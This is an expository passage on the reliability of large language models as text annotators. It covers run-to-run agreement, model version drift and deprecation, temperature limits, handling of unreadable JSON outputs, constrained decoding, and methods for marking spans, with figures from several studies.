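Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, made the same comparison on a large corpus. GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had three rounds to label 69,130 lyrics. For every lyric the model judged whether the narrator or protagonist had high or low self-esteem, had high or low self-control, sought to belong and sought recognition. The following values are Fleiss's kappas:

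| Judgment | Three rounds of GPT-4o-mini | Three rounds of one model, lowest to highest of the five | Five models in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.80 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.61 |
| Self-control | 0.72 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.48 |
| Seeking belonging | 0.58 | 0.58–0.78 | 0.44 |
| Seeking recognition | 0.47 | 0.47–0.68 | 0.42 |

On every judgment, even the least consistent model agreed with itself more than the five models agreed with one another. Each model seems to apply its own fairly stable standard for what counts as seeking recognition, and the prompt, which named the four qualities without defining them, did little to align these standards. The values come from different sets of lyrics, from 1,454 for Claude's three rounds to 68,583 for the comparison between models, so small differences mean little.

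Smith and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini with Gemini after keeping only lyrics for which each model gave the same combination of four labels in at least two rounds. Kappa for self-esteem was 0.82 on these lyrics, but the filter removed many of the difficult ones. For seeking belonging, the models agreed on 80% of the lyrics, but kappa was only 0.34 because their labels were so lopsided that chance alone would produce about 70% agreement.

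In August 2026 the team discovered that only 15,592 of the 69,130 response files from GPT-4o-mini's third round had survived. The dated version they had used in 2025, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, was still available, so they labelled the other 53,538 lyrics again with the original prompt. More than three quarters of that round's requests therefore date from 2026. Any change in OpenAI's service between the two years would lower GPT-4o-mini's kappa, and nobody can now separate that effect from ordinary variation between runs. The original program did not fix the temperature or the seed, so the results also depend on the providers' default settings.

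Gemini's complete third-round files were also lost, and the team could recover only some of the combined labels. Smith and colleagues call the new GPT-4o-mini labels a replication of the missing work, which is accurate because the 2025 outputs no longer exist.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Researchers can measure the effect of a model update by giving dated versions of the model the same tasks. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The June version was also less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, but it was better at questions that require combining several facts.

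Some difference would appear even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when a question was repeated, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A fall of 33 points is far outside that range, but a difference of a few points between versions might not be.

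The code-writing test is the most relevant to annotation because it depended on format. Chen and colleagues counted a program as usable only if it ran exactly as GPT-4 had returned it, and the share of usable programs fell from 52% with the March version to 10% with the June version. The June version had started to put code fences (lines of three backticks) around its programs, which stopped them from running. Once the fences were removed, the June version did better than the March version. An annotation script that expects bare JSON can fail for the same reason, even if every label is right.

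The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, which need not be the loss of ability that many readers took it to prove. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On such a set, a model that can't tell primes from composites scores 100% if it always answers "prime" and 0% if it always answers "not prime". Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. With equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gave the same answer would also score about 51%.

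The objection is sound, but an update that makes a model answer "no" far more often still changes the frequency of a label in a corpus, whether or not the model has lost any ability. Chen and colleagues also found evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, which could make it worse at applying a codebook.

Using a model name without a date is riskier still, because the provider can point it to an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in 2026 under one such API name, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months.

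### Which GPT-4 versions still run

A dated name protects a study only while the provider keeps that version running. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and its later update give these shutdown dates:

| Version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4-0125-preview | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | January 14, 2027 |

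As of early December 2026, no version of the original GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo is available through the standard API. The last GPT-4o versions will close in less than six weeks, on the same day as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI announced these closures on October 14, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, close with the models they were built on. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, users who had spent long periods tuning such models objected, and one planned to move to open models.

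A model may remain available after OpenAI's shutdown date, since OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for it and Microsoft sets its own retirement dates on Azure. A reader who wants to check a published study cannot count on either.

Once a model version is no longer available, nobody can test whether its labels were repeatable, try a different prompt on it or label a new text with it. If the researchers saved the outputs, others can still recalculate kappa, look for errors and compare the labels with new human ones. They can also run the old prompt on a newer model. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, but a different result from it would not show that the original labels were wrong, because the annotator has changed. If the lyrics team had discovered that its files were missing after January 14, 2027, it could not have regenerated them through the standard API.

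### Models that do not accept temperature 0

Moving to a newer model can also mean losing control of the temperature. Some reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, run only at a temperature chosen by the provider. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, ran their task three times. In each run, GPT-5 had to write 258 test cases for software models, and between 246 and 251 were valid. These similar totals do not show that the runs produced the same test cases.

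*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares 53 models, some of which do not accept temperature 0. One of its tasks, which is close to linguistic annotation, is to answer yes or no to whether a sentence in one of 30 languages contains a grammar or spelling problem. The program runs each model on this task once at temperature 0 and three times at the model's default temperature. If a model does not accept temperature 0, the program leaves the setting out, and the score still goes in the temperature-0 column, marked with an asterisk. An asterisked score on the grammar task therefore comes, in effect, from a fourth run at the default temperature.

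Burkert and colleagues tested whether temperature affects scores by comparing temperature 0 with the default on five models, using 600 grammar items per model. They counted the two settings as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lay within five points either way. Four models passed. The fifth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 3.4 points lower at its default temperature, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.5 points lower. In a similar test on translation, four out of five also passed.

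These results support comparing average scores across the two columns, but they do not show that individual labels stay the same. The test also required models that could run at temperature 0, so it provides no direct evidence about those marked with an asterisk. An annotator who uses one of those models has to measure its repeatability by running it several times.

### What a study has to record

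Camuffo and colleagues' reporting checklist includes every prompt in full, the order of the answer options, the provider, the exact model version, the dates, all settings, and the number of invalid outputs and retries. Researchers should also save label probabilities where the API returns them. They should fix the rules for combining labels in advance. Otherwise a researcher can try prompts until one gives the hoped-for result, which Camuffo and colleagues compare to p-hacking, the practice of repeating analyses until one is statistically significant.

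The lyrics study shows why the list should include the raw outputs and a backup of them. Fang and colleagues also warn that recording the version and the prompt may not be enough, since old models and outputs can be hard to recover. But Smith and colleagues could not release their annotations because the lyrics are under copyright, so outsiders cannot recalculate the kappas.

A long project also needs an audit set, a fixed sample of items with known labels that the team reruns whenever the model or provider changes. If agreement falls, the team stops before it labels more texts. The comparison is most useful while both versions are still available. A team with a half-finished GPT-4o project could label several hundred texts with GPT-4o and its replacement before January 14 to measure how much the switch will change its labels.

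Researchers can keep using an open-weight model after its developer retires it, because anyone can download the weights, archive them and run them years later. The developer cannot change that copy. Researchers who run the model themselves can also control the batch size and kernels, but they still have to record the GPU and software they used.

Open models require hardware and technical work, and their output is often worse. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a single GPU, but in Liu's question task Llama 3.1 8B averaged 57.8% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for GPT-4o mini, and was more sensitive to wording. Cunha and Macedo got only a handful of syntactically correct test cases from the same Llama model. Larger open models are more capable, but they may need several GPUs, which many linguistics departments do not have. A team that needs a closed model for quality can still have an archived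 open model label the same human-annotated sample, so that later researchers can rerun at least one of the study's annotators.

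## Output-format failures and how they are counted

A program has to extract the labels from the model's output before a researcher can compare them across runs, prompts or models, and it cannot read some outputs. A new model version may wrap its answers differently, as GPT-4 did in June 2023. Atil and colleagues warn that a change of wording between two runs can also break such a program, even if the answer is the same. Reported accuracy then depends partly on how the researcher handles the outputs that the program could not read.

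### Kinds of failure

Suppose that a prompt asks GPT-4 to label utterance 17 as "apology", "sympathy" or "other", and that the program expects `{"id": 17, "label": "apology"}`. The output can fail in several ways:

| Failure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Refusal or empty answer | `I can't help with this text.` |
| Extra prose around the label | `Sure! Here it is: {"id": 17, "label": "apology"}` |
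| Invalid JSON | `{"id": 17, "label": "apology"` |
| Missing field | `{"id": 17}` |
| Missing item | 19 labels for a batch of 20 utterances |
| Label outside the list | `{"id": 17, "label": "regret"}` |
| Several labels instead of one | `{"id": 17, "label": "apology, sympathy"}` |

Refusals, extra prose and missing brackets are syntax failures that make a JSON parser stop with an error, so the researcher notices them. A missing field, an invented label or a double label can occur in valid JSON, and these errors enter the data unless the program also checks the content against the codebook.

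A missing label can cause the most errors. If the program matches labels to utterances by position and GPT-4 skips the fifth of 20, every later label goes to the wrong utterance, even though each label is valid. Asking for an identifier with each label prevents this.

If GPT-4 labels an expression of sympathy "apology", the output is correctly formatted but the label is wrong, and only a comparison with human labels can reveal the error.

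A double label is a format failure, but it may point to a gap in the codebook. For example, "I'm sorry I missed the funeral, and I'm sorry for your loss" contains both an apology and an expression of sympathy.

### How the counting rule changes the result

Suppose GPT-4 labels 1,000 utterances as containing an apology or not. The program that extracts the labels cannot read 40 of the outputs, and 864 of the other 960 labels are correct. Accuracy is 90% (864/960) if the researcher drops the 40 failures and 86.4% (864/1,000) if the researcher counts them as errors.

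The rule affects kappa too. The following values assume that half of the utterances contain an apology, that the failures are evenly split between the two categories, and that GPT-4 used both labels equally often in its readable outputs:

| Treatment of the 40 failures | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Count them as errors, in a category of their own | 86.4% | 0.74 |
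| Replace them with "no apology" | 88.4% | 0.77 |
| Rerun them until readable, with 24 then correct | 88.8% | 0.78 |

Counting failures as errors measures the whole procedure, including whether it delivers a label, while dropping them measures GPT-4's judgement on the outputs that the program could read. If all 40 failed outputs had been readable, accuracy would have been between 86.4% and 90.4%. The 90% obtained by dropping the failures is a fair estimate of that figure only if the failed utterances were about as easy to label as the rest.

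Format failures may not be spread evenly across utterances. An utterance that quotes someone else's words is more likely to break JSON, because its quotation marks must be escaped, and it may also be harder to label. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 utterances contain an apology and that all 40 failures are among them. If GPT-4 finds 54 of the other 60 apologies, its recall is 90% when the failures are dropped but 54% over all 100. Krippendorff's alpha does not solve this problem, because with only two annotators it also drops every item that one of them left unlabelled.

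*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark in which models simulate survey answers, handles invalid outputs well. It reports accuracy both with them excluded and with each counted as a failed prediction, since they "may not be missing at random".

Models also differ greatly in how often they fail. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort 38,377 scanned documents into 16 categories. The program could not read 9 replies from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 2,771 from the smaller Mistral 7B. To compare Mistral's three prompts on the same documents, the study then removed every document for which any of the prompts had produced an unreadable reply. This raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points on each prompt. The prompts ranked in the same order as before, although the gap between two of them widened from 2.4 to 2.9 points.

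Replacing failures with a default label is riskier. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports 22 failures with GPT-4o. In 14 cases GPT-4o gave a Polish label to a Polish text, and in the other eight it returned a request for more input, typically because the text was very short. The study assigned all 22 to the negative class to keep the number of prompt variants per text constant. With so few failures, this probably made little difference. But if 90% of the 1,000 utterances and 90% of the 40 failures contained no apology, labelling the failures "no apology" would make 36 of them correct, and accuracy would be 90%, the same as if none had failed.

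### Retries, lenient parsing and manual repair

The reported failure rate also depends on what the researcher does to recover a failed output, such as retrying the request. If 4% of requests fail and each retry has an independent 4% chance of failing, retrying each failed request once lowers the rate to 0.16%. If a paper reports only the rate after the retry, readers can't tell that the model failed 25 times as often on the first attempt.

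Retries are seldom independent, because at temperature 0 the same prompt will often fail in the same way. The researcher therefore has to raise the temperature or change the prompt, so the items recovered this way come from a different procedure. Adding the error message to the new prompt can help. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* used this method on 9,558 real JSON schemas, which are formal descriptions of the fields and values that an output may contain. The method succeeded on 95% of them, typically adding one to three seconds per schema.

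Lenient parsing keeps the output and relaxes the rules for reading it. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rescored Llama 3 8B's answers to a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four names. A strict search pattern gave 35% accuracy, using a second language model to find the answers gave 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%. The strict pattern had missed answers such as "The answer is AAA R". Kurt wrote the flexible patterns after seeing the outputs the strict one had missed, so they might do less well on new outputs.

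A lenient parser can also find a label the model did not give. A program that searches for the word "apology" will label "This is not an apology" as an apology. *When Synthetic Users Fail* takes the first standalone capital letter that matches an answer option. That rule would count "A clear case of sympathy, so B" as A.

Researchers can also repair the outputs by hand, as Wulcan and colleagues did with some of GPT-4o's JSON in the study of cat records. Adding a missing bracket does not affect the label, but choosing between two labels in GPT-4's output does. If the person choosing can see the reference label, agreement will tend to rise. In the 1,000-utterance example, repairing all 40 outputs to match the reference labels would raise accuracy to 90.4% and kappa to 0.81.

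Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) automated the repair in *Let Me Speak Freely?* by having Claude 3 Haiku rewrite unreadable outputs. The error rate depended heavily on the combination of model, format and task. Claude 3 Haiku's JSON was unreadable for 60% of school mathematics problems but only 0.09% of medical diagnoses. When it gave the diagnoses in YAML, another text format, 87% were unreadable.

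### Published failure rates for GPT-4

Han, Yang and colleagues (2023) give unusually full counts of invalid outputs in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*. For a later version of the paper, they tested gpt-4-0125-preview without worked examples on 14 tasks, such as finding names in news reports or opinions in laptop reviews. They called an output invalid if its format or unexpected content made any of it impossible to read. Fifty of the 10,050 prompts (0.5%) produced invalid outputs, and eight of the tasks had none.

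One task produced 34 of the 50 invalid outputs. GPT-4 had to find the word that expresses an event, the type of event, everyone and everything involved, and the role of each, all in one output. Han and colleagues think the task's 12% invalid rate may be due to its elaborate format and difficulty. But format failures explain little of GPT-4's poor performance on the task, since its F1 was only 3.7% even though 88% of its outputs were valid.

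An output can be counted as valid even if it contains a label that was not on the list. In the news reports, GPT-4 had no invalid outputs in 2,000 prompts, but 44 of the names it found had a type that the prompt did not offer. Han and colleagues count these separately, as "undefined types", and have another category for spans that do not occur in the text.

It is unclear how many GPT-4 annotation studies publish failure counts, although Camuffo and colleagues recommend them in their checklist. If a paper reports only accuracy, readers cannot tell whether there were no failures or the researchers excluded them.

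### Sentence meanings as graphs

Failures are more likely when the output has a complicated structure. *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and two older models on Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. The nodes are events, people and things, and the links show who did what to whom. "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine" have the same graph. Annotators write these graphs as nested brackets, with a variable for each node.

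The test used 30 sentences: ten from an existing AMR collection, ten from *The Little Prince* and ten from websites published in 2023. The new sentences served as a check on memorisation, since GPT-4 might have seen the published graphs during training. GPT-4 had to produce each graph once without examples and once after five examples chosen for their similarity to the sentence. The researchers then judged the graphs by hand:

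| Share of GPT-4's graphs with | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| The basic form of an AMR graph | 100% | 100% |
| The right main event | 40% | 70% |
| The right top node | 40% | 60% |
| An acceptable analysis of the whole sentence | 0% | 10% |

To pass on basic form, a graph needed only nodes, labelled links and nested brackets, and the judges accepted node names that AMR does not allow. For the last row, an AMR expert on the team accepted any valid analysis, even if it differed from the reference graph or had small formatting errors, but almost no graphs qualified.

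Ettinger and colleagues also scored the five-example graphs automatically with Smatch, a program that measures how well a graph matches the reference, from 0 to 1. Although all the graphs had passed the check on basic form, some were so badly formed that Smatch could not run. In the version without repairs, a placeholder with a single node replaced each of these. Next, a program made three automatic repairs. It kept only the first graph if GPT-4 had written several, deleted unmatched closing brackets, and renamed variables that GPT-4 had used for two different nodes. Finally, the researchers fixed the remaining format errors by hand. The comparison was with AMRBART, a parser trained on AMR graphs:

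| | Existing AMR collection | Sentences from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no repairs | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4, automatic repairs | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, automatic and manual repairs | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| AMRBART | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Repairs closed about two fifths of the gap between GPT-4 and the trained parser on the 2023 sentences, and a quarter of it on the existing collection. The rest of the gap remained in graphs that Smatch could read, so it comes from GPT-4's analysis of the sentences. Without the repairs, GPT-4 might also have seemed much worse on new sentences, but after them the two sets differed by only 0.04.

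A further test by Ettinger and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-4 describe each sentence's events, participants and modifiers in ordinary English, without brackets. It identified all the participants in an event in 60% of cases, compared with 50% in the graphs, and did no better on modifiers. GPT-4 split the sentence "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows" into two events in both formats.

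Each set has ten sentences, so one badly broken graph can change a score noticeably. The 2023 reference graphs might also favour AMRBART, because they began as the output of another trained parser, which one of the researchers then corrected. But AMRBART scored about the same on all three sets, so any advantage was probably small.

### JSON mode, function calling and schemas

OpenAI offered three ways to reduce format failures. With function calling, introduced in June 2023, the user describes a function and its parameters, and the model returns values for them. An annotation study can define a function whose only parameter is the label, without ever running it. JSON mode followed in November 2023 and was meant to produce valid JSON, without requiring particular fields. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a mode that restricts the output to a schema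 the user supplies. In a blog post about the release, Willison points out that neither older method guaranteed valid JSON, although both usually produced it.

The new mode uses constrained decoding. The server turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. Before the model chooses each token, the server blocks any that would break the rules. For example, it allows an opening brace at the start of a JSON object but not in the middle of a field name.

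OpenAI tested how often its models followed complicated schemas:

| Model | Outputs that matched the schema |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | less than 40% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, without constrained decoding | 93% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, with constrained decoding | 100% |

Most of the improvement over the older model therefore did not depend on blocking tokens. OpenAI attributes it to training on complicated schemas. The figure for GPT-4 does not estimate its failure rate in annotation, where the format is usually much simpler. Han and colleagues found that only 0.5% of outputs from a later version were invalid.

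Even with a schema, the model can refuse, or the output can reach its length limit before the JSON is complete. OpenAI also supports only some schema features. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's service accepted 89% of a set of schemas for function calls but only 9% of a set with 100 to 500 fields each. The output nearly always followed the schemas that the service accepted. A list of permitted labels is among the simplest things a schema can express, so the limited support should seldom affect annotation.

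GPT-4 can still choose the wrong label, and the constraint can hide its difficulty with an item. Suppose that without a constraint GPT-4 would give "condolence" a probability of 0.5, "apology" 0.3 and "other" 0.2, but "condolence" is not on the list. Blocking "condolence" raises the probability of "apology" to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so "apology" becomes the label at temperature 0. The researcher no longer sees the invented label, which might have prompted a change to the codebook. Adding "none of these" or "unclear" to the list lets the model mark such cases.

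### Whether format constraints reduce accuracy

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format, which started a long dispute. Unreadable outputs could not explain the drop. On the last-letter puzzle, Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower in JSON than in free text, but only 0.15% of its JSON outputs were unreadable. Part of the cause was field order, since GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning on this puzzle, too late for the reasoning to help.

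On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode did about as well as free text, and sometimes better. With it, Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly better at choosing among 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode reduces mistakes in selecting an answer by narrowing the options.

Kurt, whose employer develops constrained-decoding software, objected that the prompts were not comparable. One JSON prompt for the puzzle told the model to "use the tool" but did not identify a tool or mention JSON or the fields. When both conditions used the same, better prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. Kurt's employer has an interest in this result, but Geng and colleagues also found small gains with Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on school mathematics rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the software.

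Later studies separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 more. Three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt requested a format without enforcement. For the open models, answering freely and then converting the answer to the format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

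The effect of a JSON format on GPT-4o's accuracy depended on the difficulty of the task. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a long JSON prompt that required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. On 100 competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.2% in free text to 44.0% in JSON. On 100 school problems, it went from 90% to 92%. Fan's explanation is that reasoning and formatting compete for the model's capacity, so a format lowers accuracy when the task is already near the model's limit.

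The kind of format also mattered. The smaller GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the competition problems in free text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the long JSON prompt and 10% when it had to call a function. When calling a function, it generally filled in the parameters without writing any reasoning first. The drop to 10% therefore reflects the missing reasoning more than the use of JSON.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement by itself cannot hurt under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning must be the same with and without the constraint, and the constraint must allow the correct answer. If $P(Y^*)$ is the probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ without the constraint, and $Z_t$ is the share of probability on permitted tokens at step *t* of that answer, then with the constraint it is

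$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall. In the "condolence" example, $Z$ is 0.5 and the probability of "apology" doubles, which helps if "apology" is correct. If the utterance is a condolence, the second condition fails and the proof does not apply. The proof also does not cover formats that change the reasoning, the case in which Tam and colleagues and Fan found harm.

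In experiments with open models, Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between fixing the format of the output and limiting the answers it may contain, for instance to exactly four letters. Limiting the answers gave more consistent gains, up to 17.4%. A list of permitted labels also limits the answers in this way.

Studies still disagree about whether format constraints reduce accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found that most of the loss came from enforcing the format. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, while merely asking for JSON changed it by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Llama 3.1 8B gained from constraints in the tests by Geng and colleagues, so the effect must depend heavily on the task, the prompt or the software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends measuring accuracy with and without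 the constraint on the model one intends to use. It also discarded an early result for Qwen that was far too low because a length limit had cut off the output during the reasoning, which can easily be mistaken for harm caused by the format.

Most of these experiments used mathematics and puzzles. Choosing a simple label takes much less reasoning, so a schema with a fixed list of labels is unlikely to reduce accuracy much, and it rules out several kinds of failure. For labels that need more interpretation, the schema can include a reasoning field before the label, or a second request can convert a free answer into JSON. Both methods let the model reason before it gives a label, but the longer output is likely to be less repeatable.

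## Experiments on finding and marking spans

A schema can guarantee that GPT-4o returns valid JSON with a permitted label, but not that a span quoted in the JSON occurs in the source text. Classification tasks don't have this problem because the model returns only a label, which the program attaches to the item it sent. In a span task, the answer must also identify a place in the source text, and a generative model can do that only by writing more text.

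Encoder models such as BERT, an older kind of language model, avoid the difficulty because they label every token of the input, so each label already has a position. But they need many labelled examples for each task and retraining whenever the categories change. A researcher who wants to start from a codebook and a prompt will usually choose a generative model, and must then decide how it should mark spans.

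### Tagging, indexing and matching

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, group the methods in use into three families. For example, the task might be to find the people (PER) and places (LOC) in "Turing was born in London."

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Tagging: copy the text and insert tags | `<entity type="PER">Turing</entity> was born in <entity type="LOC">London</entity>.` |
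| Indexing: give positions | `[1:7] = PER`, `[20:26] = LOC` |
| Matching: quote the spans | `[{"type": "PER", "text": "Turing"}, {"type": "LOC", "text": "London"}]` |

Tagging, which Yu and colleagues used for apologies, requires the model to copy the text exactly. Language models tend to change capital letters and correct typos, and even false statements, as they copy. The tagged copy then no longer lines up with the original. This is especially a problem in linguistics, where the misspelling or unusual capital may be what the researcher is studying.

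Indexing requires the model to count characters. In the example, the count starts at 1 and the second number is the position just after the span. A model receives tokens rather than characters and learns the length of each token only indirectly, so it makes an informed guess at each position. If it gave `[19:25]` for London, it would mark a space and "Londo".

Matching searches the text for the quoted words, which may occur more than once. In "I'm sorry, but he never said sorry", only the first "sorry" is an apology, but the quotation matches both. The quotation also has to be exact. One text that Semin and colleagues used had spaces around its hyphens, as in "Saint - Gaudens". Llama 3.3 70B returned "Saint-Gaudens", so the search finds no match.

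The methods also differ in cost. For a text of *n* characters with *m* spans of average length *l*, the formats that Semin and colleagues tested need about this many characters of output:

$$\text{tagging: } n + 28m \qquad \text{indexing: } 17m \qquad \text{matching: } 13 + m(29 + l)$$

For the Turing sentence this gives 82, 34 and 83 characters. If the same two names appeared in a text of 1,000 characters, tagging would need 1,056 characters and the other two methods would need no more than before.

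### What GPT-4 gets wrong when it quotes spans

Han and colleagues used matching in their tests of gpt-4-0125-preview, and sorted its errors on four of the tasks. The following figures are percentages of the errors, not of all the spans:

| Error | Product features in laptop reviews, with sentiment | Names in news | Pairs of names and their relation | Words that express events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
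| Missing: only the annotators marked it | 16.4 | 22.7 | 53.1 | 46.7 |
| Unannotated: only GPT-4 marked it | 48.5 | 11.7 | 33.9 | 38.7 |
| Invented: not in the text | 1.6 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Misplaced: wrong start or end | 11.7 | 10.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Right span, wrong type | 21.7 | 55.0 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Number of errors | 681 | 1,948 | 554 | 460 |

The last kind of error looks more common than it is because a name with the wrong type counts twice, as an answer GPT-4 missed and as a wrong answer it gave.

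GPT-4 seldom invented a span, doing so three times in 2,000 prompts on the news reports. On three of the four tasks, most of its errors were disagreements with the annotators about whether to mark something at all. A span that GPT-4 marked and the annotators did not may be GPT-4's mistake, or the annotators may have missed it. Han and colleagues suspect that poor reference labels partly explain the high number of these spans, and they suggest using GPT-4 to help annotate. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but also with GPT-4 marking too much.

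Many of the misplaced spans were nearly right. GPT-4 tended to include words that the annotators left out, giving "The University of Michigan" for "University of Michigan" and "multiple USB ports" for "USB ports". Han and colleagues therefore also used a more lenient score, which counts a span as correct if it contains the reference span or is contained in it, and the two strings have a similarity above 0.5. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both strings. For the two versions of the university's name, it is 44/48, or 0.92.

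With this rule, F1 for opinion words about a given laptop feature rose from 56.6% to 73.1%, so much of GPT-4's apparent failure on that task came from differences in span boundaries. F1 for names in news rose only from 72.3% to 74.3%, far below the 94.6% of the best model trained for the task. The rule also accepts some wrong matches, such as "Western Australia" for "Australia", which have a similarity of 0.69 but are different places.

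### Propaganda techniques and translation errors

In another 2024 paper, *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation*, Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam tried indexing to mark propaganda techniques, such as loaded language and appeals to fear. According to Semin and colleagues, the start and end positions were inaccurate because the model had no direct access to character positions, so Hasanain's team searched for the quoted text instead. In *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?* (2024), the team found that GPT-4 performed far worse than models trained on their data set and also struggled to find spans in six other languages.

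In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT-4 list the errors in machine translations, each with a category, a severity and a quotation. The prompt contained the same three worked examples for every language pair. One is a Czech translation that begins "Ve Vídni se ve Vídni", which repeats "in Vienna". Its list of errors includes an addition, "ve Vídni", and an omission, "the stop-start". A search of the translation that ignores capitals would find "ve Vídni" in two places but would not find "the stop-start", which occurs only in the English original.

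*Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) adapted this prompt. The adapted version asks for JSON and an explanation of each error. It leaves the quoted span empty for an omission and quotes all of "ve Vídni se ve Vídni" for the repetition.

The best-known result of Kocmi and Federmann is an accuracy of 96.5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of pairs of translation systems that GPT-4's error lists put in the same order as human ratings did:

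$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs of systems ranked as the human ratings rank them}}{\text{all pairs of systems}}$$

GPT-4 can rank two systems correctly without finding the right errors. If professionals mark 50 equally serious errors in system A's translations and 80 in system B's, and GPT-4 marks 70 and 100, all equally serious but in the wrong places, GPT-4 still correctly ranks A above B. The test used translations that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, so the 96.5% is good evidence that GPT-4 can rank systems, but it does not measure agreement on spans.

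The list of categories can also change which spans a model marks. An early version of the prompt included "locale convention", a category for problems with things like date and currency formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of the errors it marked into this category. For example, it flagged "euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an entrance fee of 16.50 euros. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, the model marked about half of these errors under other categories and no longer marked the rest. A researcher who adds a category to a codebook may therefore get more spans as well as different labels.

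### Six models and three span tasks

Kasner and colleagues made the broadest comparison of models with human span annotators, using three tasks. The first was to find errors in 1,200 short texts, such as weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, that language models had written from data. This task had six error categories, including "contradictory" and "misleading". The second task was to find major and minor errors in 2,854 translations from English into nine languages. The third was to find uses of 18 propaganda techniques in 100 news articles.

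The human annotators differed in expertise. Professional translators had marked the translations, and experts had marked the propaganda. For the generated texts, Kasner and colleagues tested 230 crowd workers on five texts, and only the 50 whose F1 with the researchers' own annotations exceeded 0.5 qualified.

The models received the guidelines and returned a reason, a quoted span and a category for each annotation. The following scores compare them with the human annotations. F1 is the hard version, which requires the same category:

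| Model | Generated texts: F1 | Gamma | Translations: F1 | Gamma | Propaganda: F1 | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
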